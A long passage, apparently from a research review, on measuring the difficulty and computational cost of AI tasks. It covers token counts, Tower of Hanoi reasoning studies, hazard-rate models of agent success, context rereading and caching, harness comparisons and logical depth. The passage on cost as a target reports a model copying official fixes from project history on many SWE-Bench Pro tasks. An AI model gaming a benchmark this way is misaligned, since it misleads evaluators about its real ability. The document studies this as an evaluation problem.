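Of these units, operation counts come closest to a machine-independent measure of the arithmetic that different models perform. If a model generates the same tokens on a different chip, the FLOP count stays the same, provided the evaluator uses the same counting rules and includes attention. Operation counts predict time and energy less well, especially for small models with long outputs.

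Tokens are the simplest unit for comparing attempts by one model. The count is the same on every chip and can be made without knowing the model's size. Between models with different tokenisers, most English token counts are comparable only to within a factor of about 1.5. A fivefold difference between two models is therefore far too large for the tokenisers to explain, but a 20% difference could come entirely from them.

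The best measure of the shortest possible waiting time is the number of sequential passes multiplied by the number of layers in each. System A makes 20,000 passes through 60 layers, which is 1.2 million layers in sequence, compared with 400,000 for System B. This count doesn't give the time in seconds, but adding parallel hardware doesn't reduce it if the method stays the same.

Energy and money are the right units for someone who has to supply the electricity or pay the bill, but neither is machine-independent. Evaluators need to report the measurement boundary, chip type and batch size with an energy figure, and the date with a price. If they also publish the numbers of uncached input, cached input and output tokens, readers can recalculate the cost of an old run at current prices.

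## Tasks made longer without being made harder

A model may write many tokens because a problem is hard or because an easy problem has a long solution. There is no difference between the two under one definition of difficulty.

Jung and Jung (2025) want to train language models on easy examples before hard ones, which requires a difficulty measure that works for millions of examples. Their paper, *Reasoning Steps as Curriculum*, proposes "depth of thought". A strong "teacher" model solves each example in numbered steps, and the number of steps is the example's difficulty. Adding 2 and 3 takes one step, while an algebraic equation may require substitution, factorisation and simplification. Jung and Jung argue that when people call a problem difficult, they mainly mean that it takes more intermediate conclusions to solve. Anyone can check a step count by reading the steps. Text length, by contrast,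 rises with wordiness, and a model's error during training depends on the model as much as on the task.

One objection is that the teacher may write more steps than a simple problem needs. Jung and Jung reply that this would be the teacher's fault, because a proper chain of reasoning contains only the necessary steps. But difficulty is then the smallest possible number of steps, and the teacher's answer only gives an upper limit on it. They also offer a version that is meant to correct for wordiness:

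k / log(1 + number of tokens).

With natural logarithms, an example with ten steps in 200 tokens scores 1.89. If the teacher spreads the same ten steps over 400 tokens, the score falls to 1.67, so padding makes the example look easier. If the teacher instead uses the extra tokens to split every step in two, the score rises to 3.34.

### The Tower of Hanoi

Puzzles with a known shortest solution are a better test because the teacher's habits no longer matter. In the Tower of Hanoi, N disks of different sizes start in a stack on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one.

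To free the largest disk, the player first has to move the other N − 1 disks to the spare peg, and afterwards has to move them again to put them on top of it. Each additional disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, which gives 2^N − 1 moves in total. Three disks need 7 moves and 15 disks need 32,767. Yet a program of a few lines prints the solution for any number of disks, by calling itself to move the smaller stack. Going from 3 disks to 15 makes the solution over 4,000 times longer without requiring any new idea. (Kt, which counts the logarithm of the steps, rises by only about one bit per disk.)

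In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) gave reasoning models this puzzle and three others. In Checker Jumping, n red and n blue checkers on a line have to swap sides, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models had to list every move, and one wrong move made the whole answer wrong.

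In every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, which need 127 and 255 moves. Around the same point they began to write fewer thinking tokens, although they had plenty of their token budget left. Shojaee and colleagues then put a solution algorithm into the prompt for two of the puzzles, and the models still failed at about the same sizes. They concluded that the models lack general reasoning ability and have trouble carrying out even a known procedure. This was a weak test for Checker Jumping, because the supplied algorithm tries possible moves and backs out of dead ends, which can take far more steps than the solution has.

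Step counts also don't work as a common scale across puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such crossings in training. *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus, points instead to how hard it is to choose each move. A simple rule gives the next move in the Tower of Hanoi, while Blocks World offers many options at each step. The same blocks can also be harder to rearrange if the instructions ask for the shortest solution. Good solutions are quick to find, but finding the shortest one is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of blocks grows.

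#### The replies

Lawsen's main objection is that the models reached their output limit or cut their answers short. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough to list the moves for 12 disks but not for 13. Most models failed before nine disks, so the limit can't be the reason. Lawsen suggests that they still shortened their answers, and cites one that wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Shojaee and colleagues respond in a later version of their paper that with eight disks the first wrong move came around move 40 or 50 of 255. A model that was only abbreviating its answer would not make a mistake so early. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), models had 30,000 tokens for the same puzzle and never ran out, which also suggests that output limits were not the main cause.

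Lawsen is right about River Crossing, where Shojaee and colleagues had included impossible cases. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs can't get across. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped these cases, and note that most models already fail with three pairs.

Even within one kind of puzzle, a much longer solution can be easier to find. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) repeated the river-crossing experiment with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which requires up to 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain that the five-pair case has very few valid solutions, each requiring precise planning.

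Lawsen also asked four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. The models were nearly always right and used fewer than 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics. A full list of moves would have taken about 330,000 tokens. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use programs because the code for such famous puzzles is probably in their training data. But the two tasks are different, because writing the program requires knowing the method, while listing the moves also requires applying it 32,767 times without a mistake.

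#### Small errors and sudden collapse

A collapse at eight disks may not mean that the model no longer understands the puzzle. If a model gets each move right with a probability of 99.5%, however many disks there are, and can't correct its mistakes, it will fail more often as the solution gets longer.

| Disks | Moves | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 86% |
| 7 | 127 | 53% |
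| 8 | 255 | 28% |
| 9 | 511 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.6% |

The drop is steep because each disk doubles the number of moves, though no single move becomes harder.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the current position. It still failed consistently from about eight disks. They conclude that the difficulty comes from the structure of the puzzle and not from the length of the output. That doesn't follow, because the model still had to get all 255 moves right for eight disks, and small errors could add up as they would in a single long output.

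*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) varied only the length of the task. The puzzle always had ten disks, and the model had to give the first c moves. The disks' labels were randomly shuffled so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still collapsed when c was large, and a formula for accumulating small random errors fitted the results. This is good evidence that a collapse can happen without any failure to understand the method. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet got past move 100 without a mistake with ten disks, but made its first mistake before move 50 with 12.

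### A half-life for AI agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to METR's time horizons. Suppose that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of work, measured in the time a person would need. In survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last, this is a constant hazard rate, and radioactive atoms are the standard example. If T50 is the agent's 50% horizon, its chance of success on a task of length t is

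S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

Every additional T50 of length halves the chance of success. An agent that has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. To find the 80% horizon, set S to 0.8 and take logarithms:

T80 / T50 = ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.322.

The 80% horizon is thus about a third of the 50% horizon, because the chance of completing three stretches in a row, at 80% each, is 0.8³ ≈ 51%. The 90% horizon is about a seventh of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

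In METR's data, the ratio of the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is larger than this factor of 3.1. It is about five for the earlier models and ten for Claude Opus 4.6. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (November 2026), Zhao fitted METR's curve to ten leading models in suite 1.1 and found a ratio of at least four for nine of them.

Ord changed his mind in February 2026. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that uses the Weibull curve

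S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k).

Here λ sets the time scale, and k determines whether the hazard falls (k < 1), stays constant (k = 1) or rises (k > 1). Hamilton estimated k at about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon is 0.322^(1/0.6) ≈ 0.15 of the 50% horizon. Ord warns that estimates for very high reliability remain uncertain. The 99% horizon from the Weibull curve is only a twentieth as long as the one from METR's curve, and the data are not sufficient to tell which is right.

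Zhao shows that these curves can't establish that the hazard declines within a task. Suppose an agent has a constant hazard on every task, but its half-life is one hour on half of the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. On average it succeeds at 73% of one-hour tasks, 45% of four-hour tasks and 42% of five-hour tasks. The first hour appears to eliminate 27% of attempts, and the fifth only 7% of those remaining. The hazard appears to decline because the longer tasks that the agent still completes are mostly those with the 16-hour half-life.

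Repeated attempts can help show whether the hazard is constant. If it is, an agent should succeed twice in a row on one-hour tasks as often as it succeeds once on two-hour tasks, whatever the mix of half-lives. The two successes should be less common than the single one if the hazard declines, and more common if it rises. Zhao found no clear evidence of a decline in any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older suite, the results point to a rising hazard. In suite 1.1, they do so for three of the five leading models that Zhao could test with attempts made at separate times. When Zhao used all pairs of attempts but only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise.

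This assumes, among other things, that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that goes on for longer. Long tasks may instead demand more at every step. METR's data can't distinguish between these possibilities because each task has only one length. Distinguishing between them requires experiments with the same task at several lengths.

### Long execution as a demand of its own

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one or more of these words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. If "apple" stands for 17 and "river" for −42, the total after both words is −25. Adding turns makes the task longer, but each turn requires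 the same operation.

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn. Yet even for the best of them, Qwen3-32B, the chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. Sinha and colleagues also scored each update separately, without penalising the model for starting from a wrong total, and found that accuracy per turn fell as the run went on.

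To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that it contained a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that models trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow errors with more errors. Larger models completed longer runs but still showed the effect. In these models the hazard rose within a task, the opposite of what Ord inferred from METR's curves. Models that reason in writing before each answer were not affected by their earlier mistakes.

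Written reasoning also let models complete much longer runs in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps, while DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, managed over 100. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. All of them used the same dictionary and the same rule for adding, so they differed in how long they could apply a simple rule without a mistake. A task can therefore be demanding because of its length, even when every step is easy.

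#### Text that the solver no longer needs

Even when the rewritten record contained no mistakes, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at turn 1. To update the total, a model needs only the dictionary, the latest total and the new word. The other 98 or so turns are not needed, but their presence made the models less accurate even though the sum was no harder. A program that keeps the total in a variable doesn't have this problem, and a person with a notepad can avoid it by crossing out the old totals.

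A harness can remove some of this padding before it reaches the model. In one method that *LEAD* (2026) describes for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, the model receives the rules, the strategy and the current position, but not the earlier moves, and returns one move and the resulting position. The number of moves stays the same, but the model does not have to process a growing record of them. How much the old text adds to the difficulty therefore depends on the harness as well as the model.

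### Work that splits into independent pieces

METR tries to keep length alone from inflating its task times by excluding work that anyone could easily divide. It counts solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. It also does not count searching ten million words for a few facts as a long task, because many people could each search a part. METR's typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

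This rule is sensible for time horizons, because someone who can solve one of the 1,000 problems needs more time but no more skill to solve the rest. But if success means getting all 1,000 right, an agent that solves each with a probability of 99.9% succeeds only 37% of the time. Dividing the problems among 1,000 copies of the agent saves time but doesn't improve those odds. The running totals of Sinha and colleagues can also be divided. If all the words are known in advance, ten people can each add up a tenth of the numbers and then combine their results. By METR's criterion this is hardly a long task, but the models failed because of its length.

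Whether a task can be split into independent parts also depends on what the solver knows. Someone who plays the Tower of Hanoi move by move has to make 32,767 moves in order, each starting from the position the previous one left. But each move can also be calculated directly from its step number. If m can be halved k times before it becomes odd, step m moves the (k + 1)th-smallest disk. Step 20,000 moves the sixth-smallest disk, because 20,000 can be halved five times, to 625. A similar calculation gives the two pegs. With these formulas, 32,767 people could each write down one move without seeing any of the others.

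Tasks that don't split can still contain padding. Suppose a programmer needs an hour to find the cause of a fault and then three hours of routine work to repair every place it affects. The repairs depend on the diagnosis, so METR's criterion allows this as a single task, and its length is four hours. Now suppose an agent makes the right diagnosis half the time and gets through each routine hour with a probability of 99%. Its chance of success is

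0.5 × 0.99³ ≈ 48.5%.

Under Ord's constant-hazard model, an agent with a one-hour horizon would complete 6.25% of four-hour tasks, but on this task it does almost as well as on the diagnosis alone.

Padding like this can also exaggerate progress. Suppose every task in a suite begins with an equally hard one-hour diagnosis, and the tasks differ only in how much routine work follows. An agent succeeds on 50% of tasks with no routine work, and its success rate falls by about half a percentage point with each routine hour, so its 50% horizon is one hour. If a new version makes the right diagnosis 52% of the time, its 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours. A two-point improvement in diagnosis has lengthened the horizon almost fivefold.

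The routine hours make the task harder for some solvers. An agent that makes the right diagnosis just as often but has only an 80% chance of getting through each routine hour completes the four-hour task 25.6% of the time. For this agent, the three routine hours together are about as hard as the diagnosis.

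## Overhead and wasted work in the solver

A solver can also make an attempt longer than the task requires. An AI agent that only has to edit two lines to replace an icon on a web page may first read the whole project, reason at length about the options, and check the result several times. The computation used for the same task can vary by a factor of ten or more.

### Where an agent's tokens go

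An agent works in turns. In each turn, the harness sends the model its instructions, tool descriptions, and a record of everything that has happened so far. The model reasons and writes an action, such as a command to run the project's tests. The harness carries out the action and adds the output to the record.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou et al., 2026) describes a real session in which instructions made up 99.7% of the model's first prompt. By the end, the record of earlier reasoning, actions and tool output made up 84.3% of the prompt. In the last step, step 261, the model read 166,721 tokens to write 151.

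Tool descriptions also add overhead. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, giving a Claude model the company's browser tools adds about 6,600 tokens to a request. Over 100 turns, that is about 660,000 tokens, even if the agent never opens a web page.

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traced Claude Sonnet 4.5's spending on 500 real software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Exploring the code and fixing it took 64% of the turns, and testing the fix took another 17%. In every phase, rereading earlier text accounted for the most tokens and the most cost, although one output token costs 50 times as much as one reread token at Anthropic's prices.

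Retries also use many tokens. When a model worked on the same problem four times, its more expensive runs contained more repeated views and edits of the same files. Models also tend to keep going when stuck. On the 100 problems that all eight models failed, Kimi-K2 used about two million more tokens per problem than on the 230 that all of them solved. For GPT-5, the difference was less than half a million.

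### How rereading adds up

Suppose an agent takes 100 turns and each turn adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The model reads 1,000 tokens in the first turn, 2,000 in the second and 100,000 in the last, which makes

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 1,000 × (100 × 101) / 2 = 5,050,000.

A model that rereads its full context on every turn reads about 5 million tokens over 100 turns that each add 1,000 tokens, although only 100,000 tokens are new. In general, n turns that each add a tokens require the model to read a × n(n + 1)/2 tokens, so doubling the number of turns roughly quadruples the total. The total also depends on how the harness divides up the work. If the same 100,000 tokens arrive in 50 turns of 2,000, the model reads only 2.55 million. A harness that lets the model open two files at a time can therefore halve the token count without changing the information the model sees.

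Many harnesses also shorten the record by asking the model to summarise it, which is called compaction. If the harness in this example cuts the record to 10,000 tokens whenever it reaches 50,000, the total falls to about 2.75 million, including the two readings needed to write the summaries. Chang and colleagues found that 99% of compactions in a coding agent removed more than 70% of the text. But each compaction took 156 seconds on average, and an agent may have to look up again anything the summary left out.

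#### What caching changes

Caching covers only the part of a prompt that matches the start of the previous one. In the example, that is all the old text, so the model processes each of the 100,000 new tokens once and retrieves the other 4.95 million from the cache. Claude Opus 5.5 costs $4 per million ordinary input tokens, $5 per million tokens written to the cache for five minutes, and $0.20 per million tokens read from it. Ignoring output, the 100 turns cost $20.20 without caching and $1.49 with it. Rereading old text still accounts for two-thirds of the $1.49.

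Caching doesn't change the number of tokens in the prompts, so a simple count gives 5.05 million with or without it. It removes most of the arithmetic but not the attention from each new token to the earlier ones, so the remaining work still grows with the length of the record, as Chang and colleagues point out.

How much an agent saves through caching depends on its harness. Chang and colleagues measured cache hit rates of up to 99% for agents that only add text to the end of the prompt, and of 1% or less for a research agent that rearranges its prompt at every turn. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 99.3% of 15.31 billion input tokens came from the cache in a deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

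An agent's bill also depends on how quickly its user replies. If the user in the example waits ten minutes after turn 100, the cached text will have expired, and storing its 100,000 tokens again costs 50 cents, while reading them from the cache would have cost 2 cents. In the production data of Chang and colleagues, 59.4% of coding sessions lost their cache at least once, and they estimate that this accounted for 31.5% of the total token cost.

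### One model in two harnesses

In September 2026, ARC Prize used two harnesses to test GPT-6 Astra on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which are scored by how many actions an AI needs compared with people. In the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

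| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

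With the same model and games, the best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in the other. The total costs are hard to compare because they include games the model failed, so ARC Prize also looked at the 167 combinations of game and reasoning level that the model solved in both harnesses. On these, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens than the Standard harness. A likely reason is that the model in the Standard harness has to work out again whatever it didn't write down.

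Within the Standard harness, the run without reasoning cost almost twice as much as the run at maximum effort and scored 27.5 percentage points lower. Reasoning makes each request more expensive, but a model that has understood a game can finish it in fewer requests. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern for GPT-5.6 Luna. On tasks it solved at every effort level, the model averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort. Turning reasoning off made these tasks 4.58 times as expensive.

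Changing the harness doesn't always matter this much. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results. It also tested GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step. When METR recalculated the time horizons from many random resamples of the results, Opus 4.5 had a longer time horizon in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, and GPT-5 had a longer one in Codex than in Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

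These results are compatible with ARC Prize's. The Standard harness deliberately withholds Astra's earlier reasoning, which Astra normally relies on, while METR compared harnesses that were all meant to help the model as much as possible. The commercial tools may also have been at a disadvantage, because their makers designed them for people who check in on the work. For example, GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply. METR tested only two models, so its results are weak evidence about newer ones that developers train together with a particular harness.

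### Leaderboards that report cost

Most leaderboards for AI agents used to rank them by accuracy alone. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) argued that evaluations must control for cost, and plotted the accuracy of coding agents against their cost in dollars. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) did this on a larger scale, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000.

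For each benchmark, they draw a frontier of the best accuracy available at each price, including what mixtures of agents can achieve. Suppose one agent solves 30% of the tasks for $10 and another solves 70% for $50. Choosing between them by coin toss for each task gives 50% for $30 on average, so a third agent that solves 45% for $30 is below the frontier.

The most expensive model run was on the frontier in only one of the nine benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 with the Browser-Use harness, and GPT-5 cost $171 with the SeeAct harness. Their accuracy differed by two percentage points. The ninefold difference in cost can't be attributed to the harness alone, because the models also differed.

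The frontier also depends on the unit. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for three of eight benchmarks when Kapoor and colleagues counted tokens, but for only one when they counted dollars. A frontier measured in dollars can shift without new tests, because prices change. The price of OpenAI's o3, for example, had fallen by 80% since its release.

### Reading and thinking more than the task needs

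To say how much of an agent's work was unnecessary, one has to know how much was necessary. Yin and Feng (2026), in *Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?*, built 121 small software edits for which they know the cheapest successful sequence of actions. Their cost formula is

C = αT + βN_tokens + γN_tools + δN_files,

where T is the time in seconds and the other quantities are the numbers of tokens, tool calls and files read in full. The default weights are α = 1, β = 0.02, γ = 0.5 and δ = 1.5, so reading a file adds as much as 75 tokens, on top of the tokens in the file. The wasted share is (C − C_min) / C_min, where C_min is the cost of the cheapest successful sequence.

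Replacing the icon on the web page takes at least 6 units of work. A policy that first reads all seven project files uses 66.8 units, about eleven times as much. Over all 121 edits, this policy averages 122.9 units. A policy that first estimates the size of the job, and looks further only if a check fails, averages 18.6.

These figures come from a simulator with scripted policies, and Yin and Feng wrote the first policy to be a worst case. They also had GPT-4o make five edits to a real software library, three times with each set of instructions. Even when told to read everything first, the model opened between one and four of the ten files on average. It used 18% fewer tokens when told to estimate first than when told to be thorough, but only 4% fewer than with a plain loop. At least for this model, over-exploration therefore occurs but is much milder than in the simulator.

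The weights are a matter of choice, and the term for seconds makes the total depend on the machine. The ranking of policies is more robust than the totals. Yin and Feng tried 4,000 random sets of weights, and in 99.8% of them the estimating policy still had the lowest total among the policies that solved every task.

#### Overlong reasoning

Many models have a setting for how much they reason, which makes excess reasoning easy to measure. Sun and colleagues ran eight models at different settings on four benchmarks, and compared costs only on tasks that a model solved at every setting. The highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. For GPT-5.6 Sol on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, the average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and the number of calls from 14.7 to 28.4. The extra calls also made the record longer, so rereading it cost more.

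Part of the increase goes to checking. All eight models checked their work more at higher effort on SWE-Bench Pro, on both the tasks they solved and those they failed. Checking may help, since Kapoor and colleagues found that agents that tested their answers were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed, depending on the benchmark, though this is only a correlation.

More effort doesn't reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of the 36 comparisons that Kapoor and colleagues made. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76 of 89 tasks at high effort and 73 at extra high effort, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed. But Sun and colleagues ran each of these tasks only once per effort level, and in a separate test with four runs, such losses were about as common as expected by chance. The evidence that high effort wastes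 money on easy tasks is much stronger than the evidence that it lowers accuracy.

Newer models adjust their effort to task difficulty to some extent. In *MBABench-2.0* (2026), where agents build financial spreadsheets, all agents took longer on harder tasks, and the agents whose time increased least did worst. Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 86.9 points at low effort and 90.1 at maximum effort.

Sun and colleagues propose starting at the lowest effort and repeating the task at the highest only if a check shows the first attempt failed. For every model and benchmark tested, this matched or beat the success rate of always using the highest effort. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the median saving was 41.5%. But the method needs a reliable check, and some of its gain in accuracy comes from having a second attempt.

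### Text that looks idle

A token can help a model solve a problem even if it adds nothing to the argument, so such tokens are not always padding. In filler-token experiments, researchers have a model write a row of meaningless symbols, such as dots, before its answer, and check whether it is more accurate than when it answers immediately. Some models, especially small ones trained for the purpose, solve problems after a row of dots that they can't solve without it, but others gain little or nothing.

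The dots help because a language model runs its whole network at every position in the text. Suppose the question is whether any two numbers in a list add up to 100. The network can check some pairs at the first dot and others at the second. The results don't appear in the text, but the model can retrieve them through attention when it writes the answer.

Dots can't replace every kind of reasoning. Because they are the same whatever the model has computed so far, they let it do more work in parallel but not carry out a longer chain of dependent steps. A model that writes down an intermediate result can read it back in at the first layer and continue from there.

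Conversely, experiments by Vankov and colleagues suggest that a well-written explanation may contribute nothing to the answer. To find out whether some text is padding, an evaluator has to remove it, or replace it with other text of the same length, and see whether the model still succeeds. Replacing the text tests whether the words matter, while removing it also tests whether the extra computation matters.

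### Cost as a sign, a target and a limit

Because of overhead, the number of tokens an agent uses is a poor sign of a task's difficulty. Bai and colleagues compared agents' token use on SWE-bench problems with experts' estimates of how long a developer would need, and found a rank correlation of 0.32. About 7% of the problems rated at under 15 minutes took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour.

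Much of the variation comes from the model. Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 used over 1.5 million more tokens per problem than GPT-5, and the models ranked similarly in token use on problems they all solved. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) reports that Codex and Claude Code produced work of comparable quality, at a median cost of $0.60 for Codex and $4.19 for Claude Code. If cost were used to measure difficulty, the same tasks would appear about seven times as hard for Claude Code as for Codex.

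If using less computation earns a better score, developers have a reason to reduce whatever the score counts. They can lower an output-token count by using a larger model that needs fewer tokens, or by moving work into a tool whose computation the score leaves out. Some already train models to write less. Sun and colleagues report that Kimi K3's training penalises runs that exceed a token budget. Such penalties can remove useful checks as well as waste.

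A model may use the least computation on a task by copying the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at extra high effort. When Sun and colleagues removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A score that favors low token use would reward such copying whenever it took fewer tokens than solving the problem. In these tests, high token use was not evidence that the model had solved the problem itself either.

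A cap on token use can make an inefficient agent look incapable. If the cap is 2 million tokens and counts the earlier tokens an agent rereads each turn, an agent that adds 1,000 tokens per turn reaches it after 62 turns, and one that adds 500 reaches it after 88. On a task that takes 80 turns, only the second agent can finish, even if both know how to solve it. If the cap counts only new tokens, the first agent needs 80,000 and finishes well under the limit.

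Real limits have had this effect. In Yin and Feng's test with GPT-4o, the agent told to be thorough failed all three attempts at the hardest edit. In one, it hit the provider's limit on tokens per minute. In the other two, it used up its allowed steps or made a wrong edit.

### Separating ability from overhead

Plotting success against budget avoids relying on a single cap. For every budget, the curve gives the share of attempts that succeeded without exceeding it. Two invented agents illustrate why this matters:

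| Budget in tokens | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 40% | 15% |
| 4 million | 55% | 55% |
| 16 million | 57% | 80% |

A would be the better agent under a cap of 1 million tokens, but B would be better under a cap of 16 million. The shape of the curve also indicates whether the cap is too low. METR plotted such curves and noticed that Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still improving near its limit of 8 million tokens, so it repeated the measurement with 32 million. The time horizon barely changed, so the original limit had not lowered the measured ability much.

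These curves can underestimate what an agent would achieve under a small token budget. METR's harness showed agents how many tokens they had left, and an agent with 8 million tokens may explore more widely than one limited to 1 million, so it may have made less progress by the time it has used its first million. Separate runs at each budget avoid this problem but use more compute.

A fixed harness gives every model the same instructions, tools and memory, so differences in the results come from the models. But it can suit some models better than others. Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in Browser-Use and OpenAI models did better in SeeAct, so choosing either as the standard would favour one company's models.

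Using the best harness for each model gives a better estimate of what the model can do in practice. The result then describes the model and harness together, so a developer can raise it by improving either. Trying many harnesses on the same tasks and reporting only the best result can also raise the score by chance. ARC Prize now publishes labeled results from both of its harnesses, which is the most informative option when an evaluator can run both. Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes to rely on and 99.9% with the memory features that OpenAI built for it.

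Reporting overhead separately is easier, because providers already record most of the figures. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) lists cache reads and all other tokens in separate columns, since adding them together would greatly exaggerate the computation. For the agent with 100 turns, the columns would show 4.95 million cache reads and 100,000 other tokens. Evaluators can also list the fixed instructions, compaction and failed attempts separately.

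Such a breakdown doesn't show which tokens were unnecessary. An agent may reread a file because it has forgotten the contents or because it needs to check them after an edit, and both appear in the log as the same action. Without a known minimum like Yin and Feng's, an evaluator can only tell whether a step was needed by removing it and rerunning the task.

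## Measures meant to ignore padding

Removing steps and rerunning the task takes a lot of computation, so a measure that padding can't change would be useful. Researchers have tried to base one on short programs that give the same output, on the chain of steps that must run one after another, and on the text a model writes while it reasons.

### Logical depth

The physicist Charles Bennett, in *Complexity in the Universe*, describes an object's logical depth as the plausible number of computing steps in its history. For a string of symbols x, a common version is

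depth_b(x) = min { steps(p) : U(p) = x and length(p) ≤ K(x) + b }.

The logical depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that outputs x on the reference machine U and is at most b bits longer than the shortest such program. The length of the shortest program is K(x), the Kolmogorov complexity of x on U, and someone has to choose b.

Suppose the shortest program for x has 500 bits and takes 10,000 steps, and no other program of similar length is faster. Someone then adds a loop that counts to a million before printing. The new program takes over a million steps, but the depth of x is still 10,000 because the original program still prints x. (Kt, which adds the logarithm of the time to the length, gives the same protection.)

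The choice of b determines how much extra time counts as padding. If a 12-bit program prints x in 2^25 steps and a 20-bit program does it in 1,024, the depth is about 34 million for b = 7 and 1,024 for b = 8. In *On Logical Depth and the Running Time of Shortest Programs*, Antunes, Souto and Vitányi (2013) use a closely related definition, in which p can be compressed by at most b bits. They prove that for some sequences of ever longer strings, raising b by one bit lowers the depth by an amount that grows faster than any computable function.

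Bennett's own definition treats b as a level of confidence. A string is t steps deep with b bits of confidence if, among programs typed at random that produce it, fewer than one in 2^b finish within t steps. With b = 10, the chance that a process made the string within t steps is less than one in 1,024.

A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short loop prints it at about one symbol per step. A list of a million coin tosses is also shallow, because a program that contains the whole list and copies it out is fast and only slightly longer than the shortest one. The second million digits of π may be deep. They look random, but a short program can compute π, discard the first million digits and print the next million. Nobody has proved that they are deep, and an equally short program might print them much faster.

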